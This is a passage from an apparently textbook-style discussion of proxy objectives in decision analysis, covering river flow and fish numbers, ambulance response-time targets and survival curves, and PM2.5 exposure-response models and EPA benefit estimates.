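| 2019–2021 | 6 m³/s | Numbers still low |

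Over the whole record, biomass peaked at the lower releases and fell at the highest ones. The experts had considered Low Good more likely, and this curve resembles their prediction, although biomass fell less steeply than they had expected. The match is only in shape, because the researchers had since revised the 640 kg baseline and had to rescale the old predictions before comparing them. Bradford, Korman and Sneep found no support for the experts' ideas about food and growth. Summers did not become colder as predicted, and young fish were, if anything, heavier at high summer flows. An elicited link can apparently predict the overall pattern correctly even when some of the reasoning behind it is wrong, and an analyst should then be cautious about applying it to another river.

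The very high flows were also far above those in the earlier trials. Between 3 and 6 m³/s, the fish hardly seemed to respond, so anyone extrapolating from that range would have predicted little harm from releasing more water. The researchers suggest that large boulders sheltered the fish by creating pockets of slow water, until the current became too strong. The same problem of extrapolating beyond the data arises with air pollution.

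Flow alone can't predict the number of fish, so the surrogacy condition fails. The river had about the same flow in 2011–2015 and 2019–2021 but far fewer fish in the later period. The high flows may have reduced the number of adult trout that returned to breed, or changed the riverbed. A shortage of parents doesn't explain the low numbers of coho, because more adult coho spawned in the later period than during the high flows. Whatever the cause, a link model for this river needs to include recent flows as well as the current one.

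The other concerns Chinook salmon, which declined during the first release and did not recover. Water from the dam was warmer in autumn and winter than the river had been, which probably made the eggs develop faster and the young emerge too early. This effect of the release on the fish is direct, because it doesn't depend on the area of usable habitat. The decline didn't show in total biomass because rainbow trout far outnumbered Chinook. The Chinook mattered a great deal to the local First Nations, and BC Hydro later reduced its autumn and winter releases to protect them.

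The committee had taken care to guarantee a trial of 1 m³/s, but it never took place. The experts thought 1 m³/s was the best of the permanent options, and it is still unknown whether it would have produced more fish than 3 m³/s.

### The dispute over usable habitat

Biologists disagree about whether usable area predicts fish numbers in rivers generally. Reiser and Hilgert (2018), in *A Practitioner's Perspective on the Continuing Technical Merits of PHABSIM*, note that PHABSIM has been used extensively since the 1970s and cite criticisms going back to 1985. The most sweeping recent criticism is Railsback's (2016) *Why It Is Time to Put PHABSIM Out to Pasture*. He rejects the assumption that places with many fish must be good habitat. For example, a dominant trout may keep the best feeding site to itself while its rivals crowd into worse water. An analyst who scores habitat by fish density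 would then rate the worse water higher.

Railsback also objects to how analysts measure water speed. A trout often rests behind a rock and eats what drifts past in the faster current beside it. If biologists treat the slow water at the fish's position as its preference, then apply that preference to the average speed of a cell several metres wide, they will underrate the faster flows that bring food. Something similar may explain why the simulated results for the Bridge River were too pessimistic, since boulders there made slow pockets that would not show up in the channel's average speed.

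Railsback also complains that usable area isn't a prediction about fish. A manager who learns that a release creates 5,000 square metres of usable habitat still has to guess how many fish that means, and to combine the results for different species, ages and seasons. Railsback once took part in a study that tried to test PHABSIM against changes in trout numbers. The team had to add so many assumptions to get from area to fish that the assumptions probably mattered as much as the PHABSIM results. In decision analysis terms, the analyst has calculated a proxy in great detail but left its link to the objective unstated.

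In *Comment 1*, Beecher (2017), a biologist at a state agency that had called for PHABSIM studies, considers it premature to retire the system. Stalnaker, Chisholm and Paul (2017), in *Don’t Throw Out the Baby (PHABSIM) with the Bathwater*, accept many of the criticisms but blame careless users. They argue that usable area was never meant to be the final answer, and that analysts should check the predicted habitat against where fish live, then combine it with records of flow and temperature to see how habitat changes over time. A brief shortage of habitat at a vulnerable age can limit a population even if it has plenty of room for the rest of the year.

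Stalnaker and colleagues concede that attempts to find a simple relation between usable area and fish numbers have had mixed results. They propose a weaker link, illustrated with data from Minnesota rivers. Poor habitat holds few fish, but good habitat may hold many or few, because food, temperature or something else may be limiting them. Habitat then sets an upper limit on the population, and creating more of it helps only if the population is close to that limit. The Bridge River fits this description fairly well. Lack of water plainly kept fish out of the dry channel, and adding water brought them in. The stretches that already had water supported more young fish than most streams in western North America, and the extra water achieved little there.

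Railsback recommends replacing PHABSIM with models that simulate individual fish as they feed, grow, hide and breed. These predict the number of fish at each flow, so managers can compare options directly and biologists can later check the forecast. Stalnaker and colleagues answer that such models don't yet exist for the vast majority of aquatic species. In 2011, Bradford and colleagues doubted that any available method could reliably predict how fish respond to flow. Where competing demands for water are great, they recommended either experimenting with different releases or using decision tools that account for the uncertainty.

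## Ambulance response times and survival: optimising the modelled outcome instead of the target

Biologists on the Bridge River had to use their judgement to link flow to fish, but researchers can estimate how ambulance response times affect survival from records, because dispatchers log when crews arrive and hospitals record which patients survive to discharge. Even so, governments have mostly judged ambulance services by coverage, the share of urgent calls that a crew reaches within a time limit. Perhaps the most common standard is to reach 90 percent of urgent calls within eight minutes, according to *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival* (Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan, 2007).

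Coverage is easy to explain, but it credits response times in a strange way. With an eight-minute limit, a crew that arrives after 7 minutes 59 seconds earns full credit, and one that arrives two seconds later earns none. Arriving after one minute earns no more than arriving after 7:59, and every late arrival earns nothing, however long the delay. Erkut and colleagues take the real objective to be the number of patients who survive, so coverage is a proxy for survival.

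### How English services met the eight-minute target

Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe what happened when England set a target for this proxy. The government told ambulance trusts, the public bodies that ran the service in each area, to reach 75 percent of category A calls within eight minutes by March 2001. In category A calls, the patient's life might be in immediate danger. Only three of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01. From 2002 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for every trust, and chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 trusts met the target. The ratings included no eight-minute target for less urgent calls, and only one trust reached 75 percent of those calls within eight minutes in any year. Wales had the same category A target but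 no public ranking, and its service stayed below 60 percent.

Some of the recorded improvement in English response times was not real. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, plotted how many calls had each response time. In accurate records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes. In some trusts, however, recorded times clustered just before eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. The inspectors fitted a regression to the calls between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the recorded number. They also had to allow for innocent explanations, as in one trust where the number of calls spiked at every minute because staff rounded the times they entered by hand.

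The inspectors concluded that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" response times. The largest corrections improved a trust's performance by 6 percent at most. Performance had risen by up to 20 percent since 1999, so Bevan and Hamblin accept that much of the gain was real. They worry more about practices that leave no spike. Each trust decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share of emergency calls put there varied fivefold between trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms downgraded calls that crews could not reach in time or had already reached late, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006 an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had misrecorded their times, in some cases by starting the clock late.

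Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from rural areas to towns because of the target, since they could reach more calls there within eight minutes. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011) puts national performance in 2009–10 at 74.3 percent, just short of the target. The Office also found that the focus on speed had led services to send several vehicles to the same incident, resulting in millions of unnecessary journeys. A later reform gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. The reform also added measures closer to the outcome, such as the share of stroke patients who get a brain scan or clot-dissolving treatment within 180 minutes of the call.

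Officials claimed that meeting the eight-minute target could save as many as 1,800 people under 75 a year who had acute heart attacks. Bevan and Hamblin trace this reasoning to a Scottish study of cardiac arrests that crews had attended within 14 minutes. Six percent of the patients survived, and the researchers estimated that arriving within eight or five minutes would have raised survival to 8 to 10 percent. The estimate depends on when crews actually arrive, so changing the recorded time doesn't save lives. Bevan and Hamblin therefore recommend also measuring how often crews restart a patient's heart. If response times improve but that rate doesn't, someone should ask how the times improved.

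### From minutes to survival

Most research on response times and survival concerns cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping. In 1993 Larsen and colleagues fitted a straight line to records from King County, Washington. Their patients all had ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm that an electric shock can correct, and "survival" meant leaving hospital alive. The line starts at 67 percent at the moment of collapse. It falls by 2.3 percentage points for each minute before someone starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), by 1.1 points for each minute before the first shock, and by 2.1 points for each minute before advanced care, such as drugs and a breathing tube. If a single crew brings all of this $t$ minutes after the collapse, the probability of survival is

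$$s(t) = 0.67 - 0.055\,t.$$

The line predicts zero survival at 0.67 / 0.055, or about 12 minutes, and an impossible −15.5 percent at 15 minutes. Erkut and colleagues report that where the line predicted no survivors, actual survival rates ranged from 3 to 20 percent.

Valenzuela and colleagues avoided this problem in 1997 with a logistic curve, which flattens out as it approaches zero and never crosses it. They combined King County patients with a smaller group from Tucson, Arizona. If CPR and the first shock both come at $t$ minutes, their formula becomes

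$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.260 + 0.245\,t}}.$$

In 2003, De Maio and colleagues fitted another logistic curve to data on patients in Ontario. They included people whose heart rhythm a shock can't correct, and they used ambulance response time instead of time since the collapse.

| Minutes | Meets the eight-minute target | King County, straight line | King County and Tucson, logistic | Ontario, logistic |
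|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 61.5% | 50.4% | 28.1% |
| 4 | Yes | 45.0% | 32.7% | 15.1% |
| 7 | Yes | 28.5% | 18.9% | 7.5% |
| 9 | No | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| 12 | No | 1.0% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| 15 | No | −15.5% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

None of the survival curves drops suddenly at eight minutes. On the King County and Tucson curve, a patient's chance of survival differs by only about a tenth of a percentage point between 7:59 and 8:01. On the Ontario curve, cutting a response from nine minutes to seven adds about 3 percentage points and brings it within the target. Cutting a response from three minutes to one adds about 9 points, but doesn't improve performance against the target because the response already met it.

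The straight line would mislead a planner even before it turns negative. If survival falls by the same 5.5 points with every minute, the plan with the most expected survivors is always the one with the lowest average response time. Cutting a wait from 20 minutes to 13 would be worth as much as cutting one from 10 to 3. On the King County and Tucson curve, the first cut adds about 4 points and the second about 28. Replacing the negative values with zero would remove the impossible predictions, but the planner would then treat everyone who waits longer than 12 minutes as beyond help. Since King County supplied most of the patients for both formulas, the difference between them at long delays has a lot to do with the choice of equation.

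### Placing ambulances by expected survivors

Erkut and colleagues used a survival curve to decide where to put ambulance stations. If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the utility that the link model induces for a response time is simply the probability of survival. The planner can open a limited number of stations and chooses their sites to maximise

$$\sum_i d_i\, s(t_i),$$

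where $d_i$ is the number of urgent calls from neighbourhood $i$ and $t_i$ is the response time from the nearest open station. A coverage model maximises the same sum with a different $s$, equal to 1 within the time limit and 0 beyond it.

Erkut and colleagues illustrate the difference with two towns 18 minutes apart, one with ten calls and the other with one, and a response-time limit of nine minutes. A coverage model puts the station halfway between the towns, where it covers all eleven calls. If the survival probability is $e^{-t}$, with $t$ in minutes, moving the station into the larger town multiplies the expected number of survivors by more than 7,000. They admit that the example is pathological, because $e^{-t}$ falls far faster than real survival. With the Ontario curve, the halfway station gives 0.5 expected survivors and the station in the larger town gives 3.4, still almost seven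 times as many.

The move reduces the chance of survival in the smaller town from 4.6 percent to about 0.5 percent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much people value equal access to help, which a survival curve cannot show. Erkut and colleagues note that equal access raises costs, since saving a life can cost much more in sparsely populated areas than in a city. A planner who cares about both survival and fairness should treat fairness as a separate objective.

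A realistic test used data from Edmonton, Canada, with 180 neighbourhoods and 16 possible station sites. The survival estimates came from the King County and Tucson formula, averaged over things a dispatcher can't know in advance, such as whether anyone saw the collapse and whether a bystander gave CPR. The least reliable assumption was that an unseen collapse goes unreported for 30 minutes on average. Changing this to five minutes raised predicted survival by 3.6 percentage points beside a station but by only 0.2 points 45 kilometres away.

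The simplest coverage model produced plans with up to 7.7 percent fewer expected survivors than the best plan, depending on the number of stations. Minimising average distance produced plans with up to 23.5 percent fewer. The coverage model tended to extend the service to places just inside the limit, where a patient's chances were already poor, and its plan for nine stations had fewer expected survivors than its plan for eight. Its plan for 13 stations covered the whole city, so a fourteenth could not increase coverage, whereas in the survival model every additional station increased the expected number of survivors.

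These simple models assume that travel times are fixed and that an ambulance is always free. Erkut and colleagues also tried models that drop both assumptions. Here are the expected numbers of survivors with six ambulances, each busy 30 percent of the time.

| What the planner optimises | Ignoring both uncertainties | Allowing for both |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 697 | 745 |
| Coverage | 762 | 809 |
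| Survival | 809 | 809 |

Once the coverage model allows for uncertainty, it does about as well as the survival model. An ambulance with an expected time of seven minutes will sometimes miss an eight-minute limit, and one with an expected time of nine will sometimes meet it, so the probability of meeting the limit declines gradually with distance, much as survival does. Erkut and colleagues compared the two refined models in 126 combinations of fleet size and workload. The survival model gave more expected survivors in 43 of them, fewer in 32 and the same number in 51. It could do worse because their method of solving these models doesn't always find the best plan. The benefit of modelling survival therefore came mainly from removing the sharp cutoff at the time limit, which a more realistic coverage model also does.

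Modelling survival also gives a result that is meaningful to funders. A tenth station would cover 23 more calls in the coverage model and save 15 lives a year in the survival model. But the 15 lives are an overestimate, because the calculation treats every urgent call as a cardiac arrest. In nearby Calgary, chest pain, cardiac arrest and other heart problems made up only 17.4 percent of the highest-priority calls. The percentage comparisons are more reliable, although they still assume that other emergencies get worse with time in a similar way.

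Erkut and colleagues tried three survival curves, got the same sites each time, and concluded that the exact shape of the curve matters little. The test is weaker than it looks, because one curve was half as high as another throughout. Halving everyone's chance of survival halves the expected survivors under every plan, so the best plan can't change. But the height of the curve would matter a great deal to a city deciding whether a tenth station was worth its cost.

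A survival curve would not stop people from manipulating the times either. Erkut and colleagues used theirs to choose sites, and nobody's job depended on the score. If a government instead rated trusts on how many survivors a curve predicts from their recorded times, staff could gain by recording any response as a minute shorter than it was. Without a threshold, there would be no cluster of times at eight minutes for inspectors to notice. Counting actual survivors would be safer, though a small service has so few cardiac arrests that its survival rate would fluctuate from year to year.

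### Patients who wait equally long

Response time alone fails the surrogacy condition. In *Cardiac arrest and resuscitation*, Eisenberg, Horwood and colleagues (1990) collected survival rates from 29 cities, which ranged from 2 to 25 percent. Survival was generally lower in cities that sent a single crew than in cities that sent a first crew quickly and a more highly trained one after it, apparently because the first crew started CPR early. A curve relating response time to survival in one kind of system can therefore mislead a planner working in another.

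Bystanders and other emergency workers can also help the patient before the ambulance comes, and the ambulance's response time doesn't capture this direct effect on survival. In a study of casinos that Erkut and colleagues cite, security guards learned to give CPR and use defibrillators. Of the patients who got a shock within three minutes of collapsing, 74 percent survived, compared with 49 percent of those who got one later. A planner who uses only $s(t)$ would see no benefit in training the guards, but one who uses Larsen's formula would, because it has a separate term for CPR. If a guard starts CPR five minutes before the ambulance arrives, predicted survival rises by 5 × 2.3 = 11.5 percentage points with no change in the response time.

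Blackwell and Kaufman, whom Erkut and colleagues quote, found little evidence that tightening the response-time standard would improve survival unless crews arrived within five minutes. This may be consistent with the curves, which are steepest in the first few minutes. Cutting a typical wait from ten minutes to nine should save few additional cardiac arrest patients, so a study would need a very large number of patients to detect the gain.

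### The fire service's fatality functions

Fire departments also plan by response time. Thomson (2012) mapped 26 fire companies that New York City had closed in 2003 or proposed to close in 2011, and found 21 of them in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical emergencies. The department had looked for places with short average response times, but those times were short because the city had put more companies where there were more fires. In terms of the formula above, the department considered $t_i$ and gave too little weight to $d_i$.

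British officials had a link model for this purpose, in a computer toolkit for planning fire cover. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *2012 updates to the Fire Service Emergency Cover toolkit* (2013) proposed new formulas for the probability that a person dies, among all those whom an incident kills or injures or whom firefighters rescue. Each type of emergency gets its own formula, which avoids the problem of treating every call as a cardiac arrest. For rescues from water, with the first fire engine arriving after $t$ minutes, the death rate is

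$$0.1029\, e^{0.0567\,t}.$$

In water rescues, arriving after five minutes instead of ten lowers the death rate from 18.1 to 13.7 percent. The department suggested valuing each death prevented at about £1.6 million, a figure from road safety, which makes the five minutes worth about £71,000 for each person involved. For people who are unconscious or have chest pain, the corresponding formula gives a reduction of 0.9 percentage points. The same five minutes therefore prevent almost five times as many deaths per person in water rescues. A planner can multiply each reduction by the number of people involved in that type of incident to estimate the total deaths prevented.

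Runefors (2019) built a similar model for house fires in *Measuring the Capabilities of the Swedish Fire Service to Save Lives* and found that the records behind such formulas need checking. Swedish fire services reported rescues at 146 fires in 2017. He read the reports and interviewed commanders, and counted a rescue only if someone would have died or been severely injured had the firefighters come 30 minutes later. Only 42 of the fires met this test, with 51 people rescued. If British records are similar, many of the people in the department's figures were never in much danger, and the formulas understate the risk to those who were in danger.

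Runefors compared the rescues with fatal fires from 2009 to 2015 and used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of rescue depends on response time. Because he had seven years of deaths and only one year of rescues, he entered each rescue seven times. This balances the two groups but adds no new information about rescues. As with cardiac arrest, response time was not the only factor. People in apartments were more likely to be rescued, possibly because neighbours smelled the smoke and called early.

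The exponential formula for water rescues gives a probability of death above 100 percent after about 40 minutes, which a logistic curve can't do. Fire engines rarely take that long, so the error may seldom matter in practice. The department suggested a maximum response time of 120 minutes, but only to save computing time, and at 120 minutes the formula predicts about 93 deaths for every person involved.

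## Fine-particle pollution and deaths: extending a link beyond the observed range

Researchers who studied ambulance response times had records of both short and long waits, so they could see where a straight line misestimated survival. For decades, researchers who linked air pollution to deaths could not make the same check at high pollution levels, because they had followed people in fairly clean American and European cities. But governments also wanted to know how many people pollution was killing in Asian cities with far dirtier air.

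The pollutant is PM2.5, airborne particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. Scientists measure its concentration in micrograms per cubic metre of air, shortened here to micrograms. The concentration is a proxy for the deaths a regulator wants to prevent. Epidemiologists call the link model an exposure-response curve.

### From a concentration to a number of deaths

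The evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers enrol a large group of people, record whether they smoke and what work they do, estimate the pollution they breathe over several years, and track who dies. Comparing people in dirtier and cleaner air gives a relative risk, $RR$, which is the death rate at one concentration divided by the rate in clean air.

Suppose that $RR$ is 1.08 in some town. Of every 108 deaths there, 100 would have happened in clean air too, so pollution accounts for 8 out of 108, or 7.4 percent. In general,

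$$\text{attributable deaths} = \text{baseline deaths} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{RR}\right),$$

where baseline deaths are all the deaths recorded at the current level of pollution. Everyone dies eventually, so an attributable death is one that came early.

Suppose, for illustration, that every 10 micrograms raises the risk by 8 percent. At a concentration $z$, the relative risk is $1.08^{z/10}$. The attributable share is 7 percent at 10 micrograms and 54 percent at 100. But according to *An Integrated Risk Function for Estimating the Global Burden of Disease* (Burnett, Pope and colleagues, 2014), the cohorts then available, mostly American, covered annual averages of only about 5 to 30 micrograms, while the average in some Asian cities exceeds 100. Unlike the straight survival line, this formula never gives an impossible answer, so the analyst can't tell from the result that a concentration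 is outside the observed range.

Earlier global estimates avoided the steep extrapolation by flattening the curve at high concentrations. In one version, risk rose up to 50 micrograms and then stayed constant. In another, it rose with the logarithm of the concentration. Both took their slopes from a single American cohort whose members were exposed to concentrations below 22 micrograms. The modellers flattened the curves mainly because extending them in a straight line would have made polluted air look implausibly dangerous compared with smoking. Three invented curves that agree at 10 micrograms show how much the estimated risk depends on the choice of curve.

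| Curve | Share of deaths at 10 micrograms | At 30 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent more risk for every 10 micrograms | 7% | 21% | 54% |
| The same, but constant above 50 micrograms | 7% | 21% | 32% |
| Logarithmic | 7% | 10% | 14% |

In a city with 50,000 deaths a year and 100 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, the three curves give about 27,000, 16,000 and 7,000 deaths attributable to pollution. A study of cities below 30 micrograms couldn't distinguish the first two curves, however many people it enrolled.

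### Filling the gap with tobacco smoke

Burnett, Pope and colleagues looked at smokers, people who live with smokers, and people who cook over coal or wood, all of whom breathe more particles than the residents of American cities. They converted each exposure into an equivalent concentration of outdoor PM2.5. A cigarette delivers about 12,000 micrograms of particles and a person breathes about 18 cubic metres of air a day, so smoking one cigarette a day counts as 12,000 / 18, or about 667 micrograms per cubic metre. Living with a smoker counts as 20 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and cooking over solid fuel as about 300 for women and 200 for men.

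They then fitted one curve to all of this evidence, separately for each of five causes of death or illness: heart disease caused by blocked arteries, stroke, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, lung cancer, and lower respiratory infections in young children. The Integrated Exposure-Response model has the form

$$RR(z) = 1 + \alpha\left\{1 - \exp\left[-\gamma\,(z - z_0)^{\delta}\right]\right\},$$

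where $z_0$ is the concentration below which the model assumes no extra risk. The term in braces starts at 0 and approaches 1, so the relative risk can never exceed $1 + \alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, for example, pollution can never account for more than 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5 percent, of deaths from that cause. The parameters $\gamma$ and $\delta$ control how quickly the curve reaches its ceiling.

The curve relating exposure to risk needs a ceiling because it has to cover smokers. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day has an equivalent exposure of more than 13,000 micrograms per cubic metre. If risk rose by a compounding 8 percent for every 10 micrograms, their relative risk would be a number with 45 digits.

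The model assumes a form of the surrogacy condition, in which the source of the particles gives no further information about risk once the analyst knows the mass a person inhales. Burnett, Pope and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of smoke may well differ in toxicity, and that they had little evidence on this. They also had to assume that 20 short bursts of smoke do as much harm as the same mass breathed steadily all day, and that smoking and outdoor pollution don't amplify each other. Cigarettes also deliver nicotine and carbon monoxide, which can affect the heart independently of the particles.

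The tobacco data didn't quite fill the gap either. There were no studies of cooking smoke for heart disease and stroke. The curve therefore had no data in the range where the most polluted cities fall, between people living with smokers (50 micrograms or less) and people who smoked one to three cigarettes a day (roughly 1,300).

One test used data within that gap from a Chinese study that had followed 71,000 people in 31 cities where estimated PM2.5 ranged from 38 to 166 micrograms. Burnett, Pope and colleagues divided the range into four groups and compared the average rise in risk from one group to the next.

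| Cause of death | Observed in China | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.14) | 1.05 |
| Stroke | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) | 1.08 |
| Lung cancer | 1.10 (0.99 to 1.22) | 1.09 |

The steps average 29 micrograms, so the illustrative 8 percent curve would predict 1.25, above the upper limit for all three causes. This is reasonable evidence that the curve flattens. But the Chinese study measured dust of all sizes, and its researchers assumed that a third of it was PM2.5. Errors in measuring exposure tend to make a link look weaker than it is, so the true slope may have been steeper than either column shows.

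### Replacing tobacco with more outdoor studies

Four years later, *Global estimates of mortality associated with long-term exposure* (Burnett, Chen and colleagues, 2018) removed the tobacco and cooking data. Its Global Exposure Mortality Model draws on 41 cohorts exposed to outdoor pollution in 16 countries. The men in one Chinese cohort were exposed to as much as 84 micrograms. In 2015, 97 percent of the world's population lived in countries whose average was below that.

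With $z$ now standing for the concentration above 2.4 micrograms, the lowest level in any of the cohorts, the model is

$$RR(z) = \exp\left\{\frac{\theta \ln(1 + z/k)}{1 + \exp[-(z - \mu)/\nu]}\right\}.$$

The parameter $\theta$ sets the size of the effect. The logarithm eventually flattens the curve, but the denominator shrinks as $z$ grows, which counteracts the flattening over part of the range. The fitted curve rises steeply at first and then in nearly a straight line. Beyond the data, the logarithm flattens it, because Burnett, Chen and colleagues wanted to limit the predicted risk where they had no observations. Their curve at 150 micrograms therefore also depends on a modelling choice.

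The new model attributes 8.9 million deaths in 2015 to outdoor PM2.5 (95 percent interval 7.5 to 10.3 million), compared with 4.0 million (3.3 to 4.8 million) from an updated version of the earlier model. Cohen, Brauer and colleagues (2017), in *Estimates and 25-year trends of the global burden of disease*, used the earlier approach and estimated 4.2 million. The higher figure would mean that outdoor particles kill more people than cigarettes, which cause about 6.3 million deaths a year. The two models' intervals don't overlap, so neither comes close to covering the uncertainty about which curve is right.

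Burnett, Chen and colleagues used the same concentrations and baseline death rates for both models, so we can trace the difference between the models' estimates. They also ran the new model on the same five causes of death as the old one.

| Region | Average PM2.5 | New model, nearly all non-accidental deaths | New model, five causes | Old model, five causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and United States | 7.9 | 213,000 | 121,000 | 95,000 |
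| China | 57.5 | 2,470,000 | 1,946,000 | 1,110,000 |
| India | 74.0 | 2,219,000 | 1,867,000 | 1,022,000 |
| World | 43.7 | 8,915,000 | 6,889,000 | 4,002,000 |

Of the extra 4.9 million deaths, about 2.9 million come from the steeper curves for the same five causes and 2.0 million from counting other causes. In Canada and the United States most of the increase comes from the other causes, while in India most of it comes from the steeper curves.

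When Burnett, Chen and colleagues left out the Chinese cohort, which supplied the evidence at high concentrations, the estimated death rates fell by only 14 percent on average. They attribute much of the higher total to dropping the tobacco data. The old model assigned smokers vastly more PM2.5 than people in polluted air, but smokers' risk of heart disease isn't proportionately higher, and this pulled the model's curve down at the concentrations found in cities. The Chinese cohort is mainly useful for checking that the outdoor curve keeps rising. It is a single study of men, and Burnett, Chen and colleagues ask for more cohorts in highly polluted places.

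*Development of a Method to Determine the Environmental Burden of Diseases* (2024) describes a further check against Chinese census data, in which the new model's predictions matched the pattern of death rates across the country better than the old model's. But the census analysis didn't account for smoking, so some of the pattern may arise because people smoke more in places with dirtier air.

A government deciding how much pollution to remove needs the slope of the curve more than the total number of deaths. For a 20 percent cut in PM2.5 everywhere, the old model predicts 452,000 fewer deaths a year and the new one 1,443,000, so they differ by a factor of three, compared with two for total deaths. The choice of curve can also change where a cut does the most good. The following results show the deaths avoided per microgram removed for a 20 percent cut, using the same five causes of death.

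| Region | Old model, deaths avoided per microgram | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and United States | 12,700 | 17,700 |
| India | 7,300 | 22,200 |

According to the old model, removing a microgram from North American air saves more lives than removing one from Indian air, although India has several times as many people. According to the new model, removing a microgram saves more lives in India. If the new model also counts the other causes of death, the number of lives saved is roughly the same in both regions.

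### The combined curve

Researchers have since combined these models into one, called Fusion. *Meteorologically Driven Changes in Future Global Air Quality* (2026) explains how Fusion is built and uses it to project the health effects of a changing climate. At the low concentrations typical of the United States today, Fusion mostly follows the log-linear model, in which each additional microgram raises the risk by the same percentage, as in the 8 percent example. At higher concentrations, it uses functions that flatten, so the relative risk stays biologically plausible. Its predictions fall within the range of the older models' predictions.

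This is a sensible compromise, but averaging curves adds no observations at 100 micrograms. The appeal to biological plausibility also resembles the reasoning behind the earliest bent curves. To keep the uncertainty visible, an analyst could treat the competing curves as hypotheses, as the biologists on the Bridge River did, and give each a probability. With equal probabilities, the 20 percent cut would prevent about 950,000 deaths on average. An analyst who trusts one curve more can give it a higher probability.

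### How clean is clean enough?

Nobody breathes air free of PM2.5, so a cohort study can't use such air as a comparison. Every model therefore needs a starting point below which it counts no harm, and in a fairly clean country the starting point can matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose everyone in a country breathes 7.9 micrograms, 3 million people die each year, and the 8 percent curve applies above the starting point.

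| Starting point | Where the figure comes from | Attributable deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fusion | 177,000 |
| 2.4 micrograms | Lowest level in the 41 cohorts | 124,000 |
| 5.8 micrograms | Lowest level in a large American cohort | 48,000 |
| 8.8 micrograms | Level that 5 percent of that cohort fell below | 0 |

The 2014 model drew its starting point at random between 5.8 and 8.8 micrograms. Burnett, Pope and colleagues stressed that they had no convincing evidence of a level below which air was harmless. Their data included too few people breathing cleaner air to estimate a curve there.

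Researchers later looked for such people. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Low Levels* (2024) summarises three large projects in the United States, Canada and Europe. All three found more deaths at higher PM2.5 even below the current American and European limits, with no sign of a threshold. A 2025 review, *Particulate matter air pollution*, reports that the projects saw the association at levels as low as 4 micrograms. *How low can you go?* (2022) reports that the curve is steeper below 5 micrograms than above, and that including this evidence raises the estimated world total by 1.5 million deaths a year.

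The direction of the effect is therefore consistent, but the three projects found very different slopes and shapes, both between studies and within them. Other differences between people could also account for part of a small effect. *Risk estimates of mortality attributed to low concentrations* (2016) studied Canadians exposed to an average of 6.3 micrograms per cubic metre and found a raised risk at very low levels, with wide margins of error. The estimated effect shrank after more detailed adjustment for people's habits.

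*Apparent Temperature and Air Pollution vs. Elderly Population Mortality in Metro Vancouver* (2011) argued that not all scientists agreed that pollution near the American and Canadian guideline levels raises mortality. In Vancouver, where PM2.5 averaged about 5 micrograms, temperature explained about 37 percent of the variation in deaths from heart and lung disease among the elderly, and PM2.5 only 1 percent. But this analysis related deaths to conditions over about a week in a single city, so it could easily miss the harm from years of exposure, which the cohort studies measure.

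The argument about thresholds matters more for some decisions than for others. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its annual limit for PM2.5 from 12 micrograms to 9. On the 8 percent curve, going from 12 to 9 means about 2 percent fewer deaths, whether or not harm continues below 4 micrograms. Harm below 4 matters much more when estimating a national total of deaths from PM2.5, or the benefit of a rule that cleans the air in places already well below the limit.

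### Current practice, and the EPA's missing estimate

Researchers still use the 2018 model widely. *Impact of Anthropogenic Emission Estimates on Air Quality and Human Health Effects* (2025) applies it worldwide with the starting point of 2.4 micrograms, and *Projected Health and Economic Benefits of Air Quality Targets in China* (2026) uses it to predict what stricter Chinese targets would achieve. The EPA's recent analyses of deaths from pollution used the log-linear model.

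The EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on these deaths in its rules. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January 2026, when the agency released its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines and similar machines. In that analysis, the EPA said it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone. An internal email extended this policy to every proposal from the EPA's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

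It is less clear whether the agency still counts the deaths without putting a dollar value on them. A spokeswoman said that leaving out the dollar value does not mean ignoring the effect on health (Los Angeles Times, *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings*, 2026). But the document, quoted in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, commits officials only to quantifying emissions until they trust the models enough to put a value on the benefits. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, criticises the agency in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) for leaving out quantified benefits as well as monetary ones. Readers of such an analysis see the proxy, emissions, in tonnes and the costs in dollars, but have to guess how emissions affect deaths.

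The EPA says it leaves the benefit blank because its earlier figures gave a false sense of precision, especially now that emissions have fallen and the effects have become more uncertain. The dispute over the curves partly supports this complaint, since a single number for deaths does not show how large the disagreement is. But Joseph Goffman, who ran the air office under President Biden, told Hirji that the agency could publish a range instead, as it had done before. Richard Revesz, an environmental law expert at New York University, argues in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that with the benefit left blank, a rollback looks good only because the analysis omits its main consequence. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, people favoured whichever dimension came in numbers, which suggests that his concern is justified.

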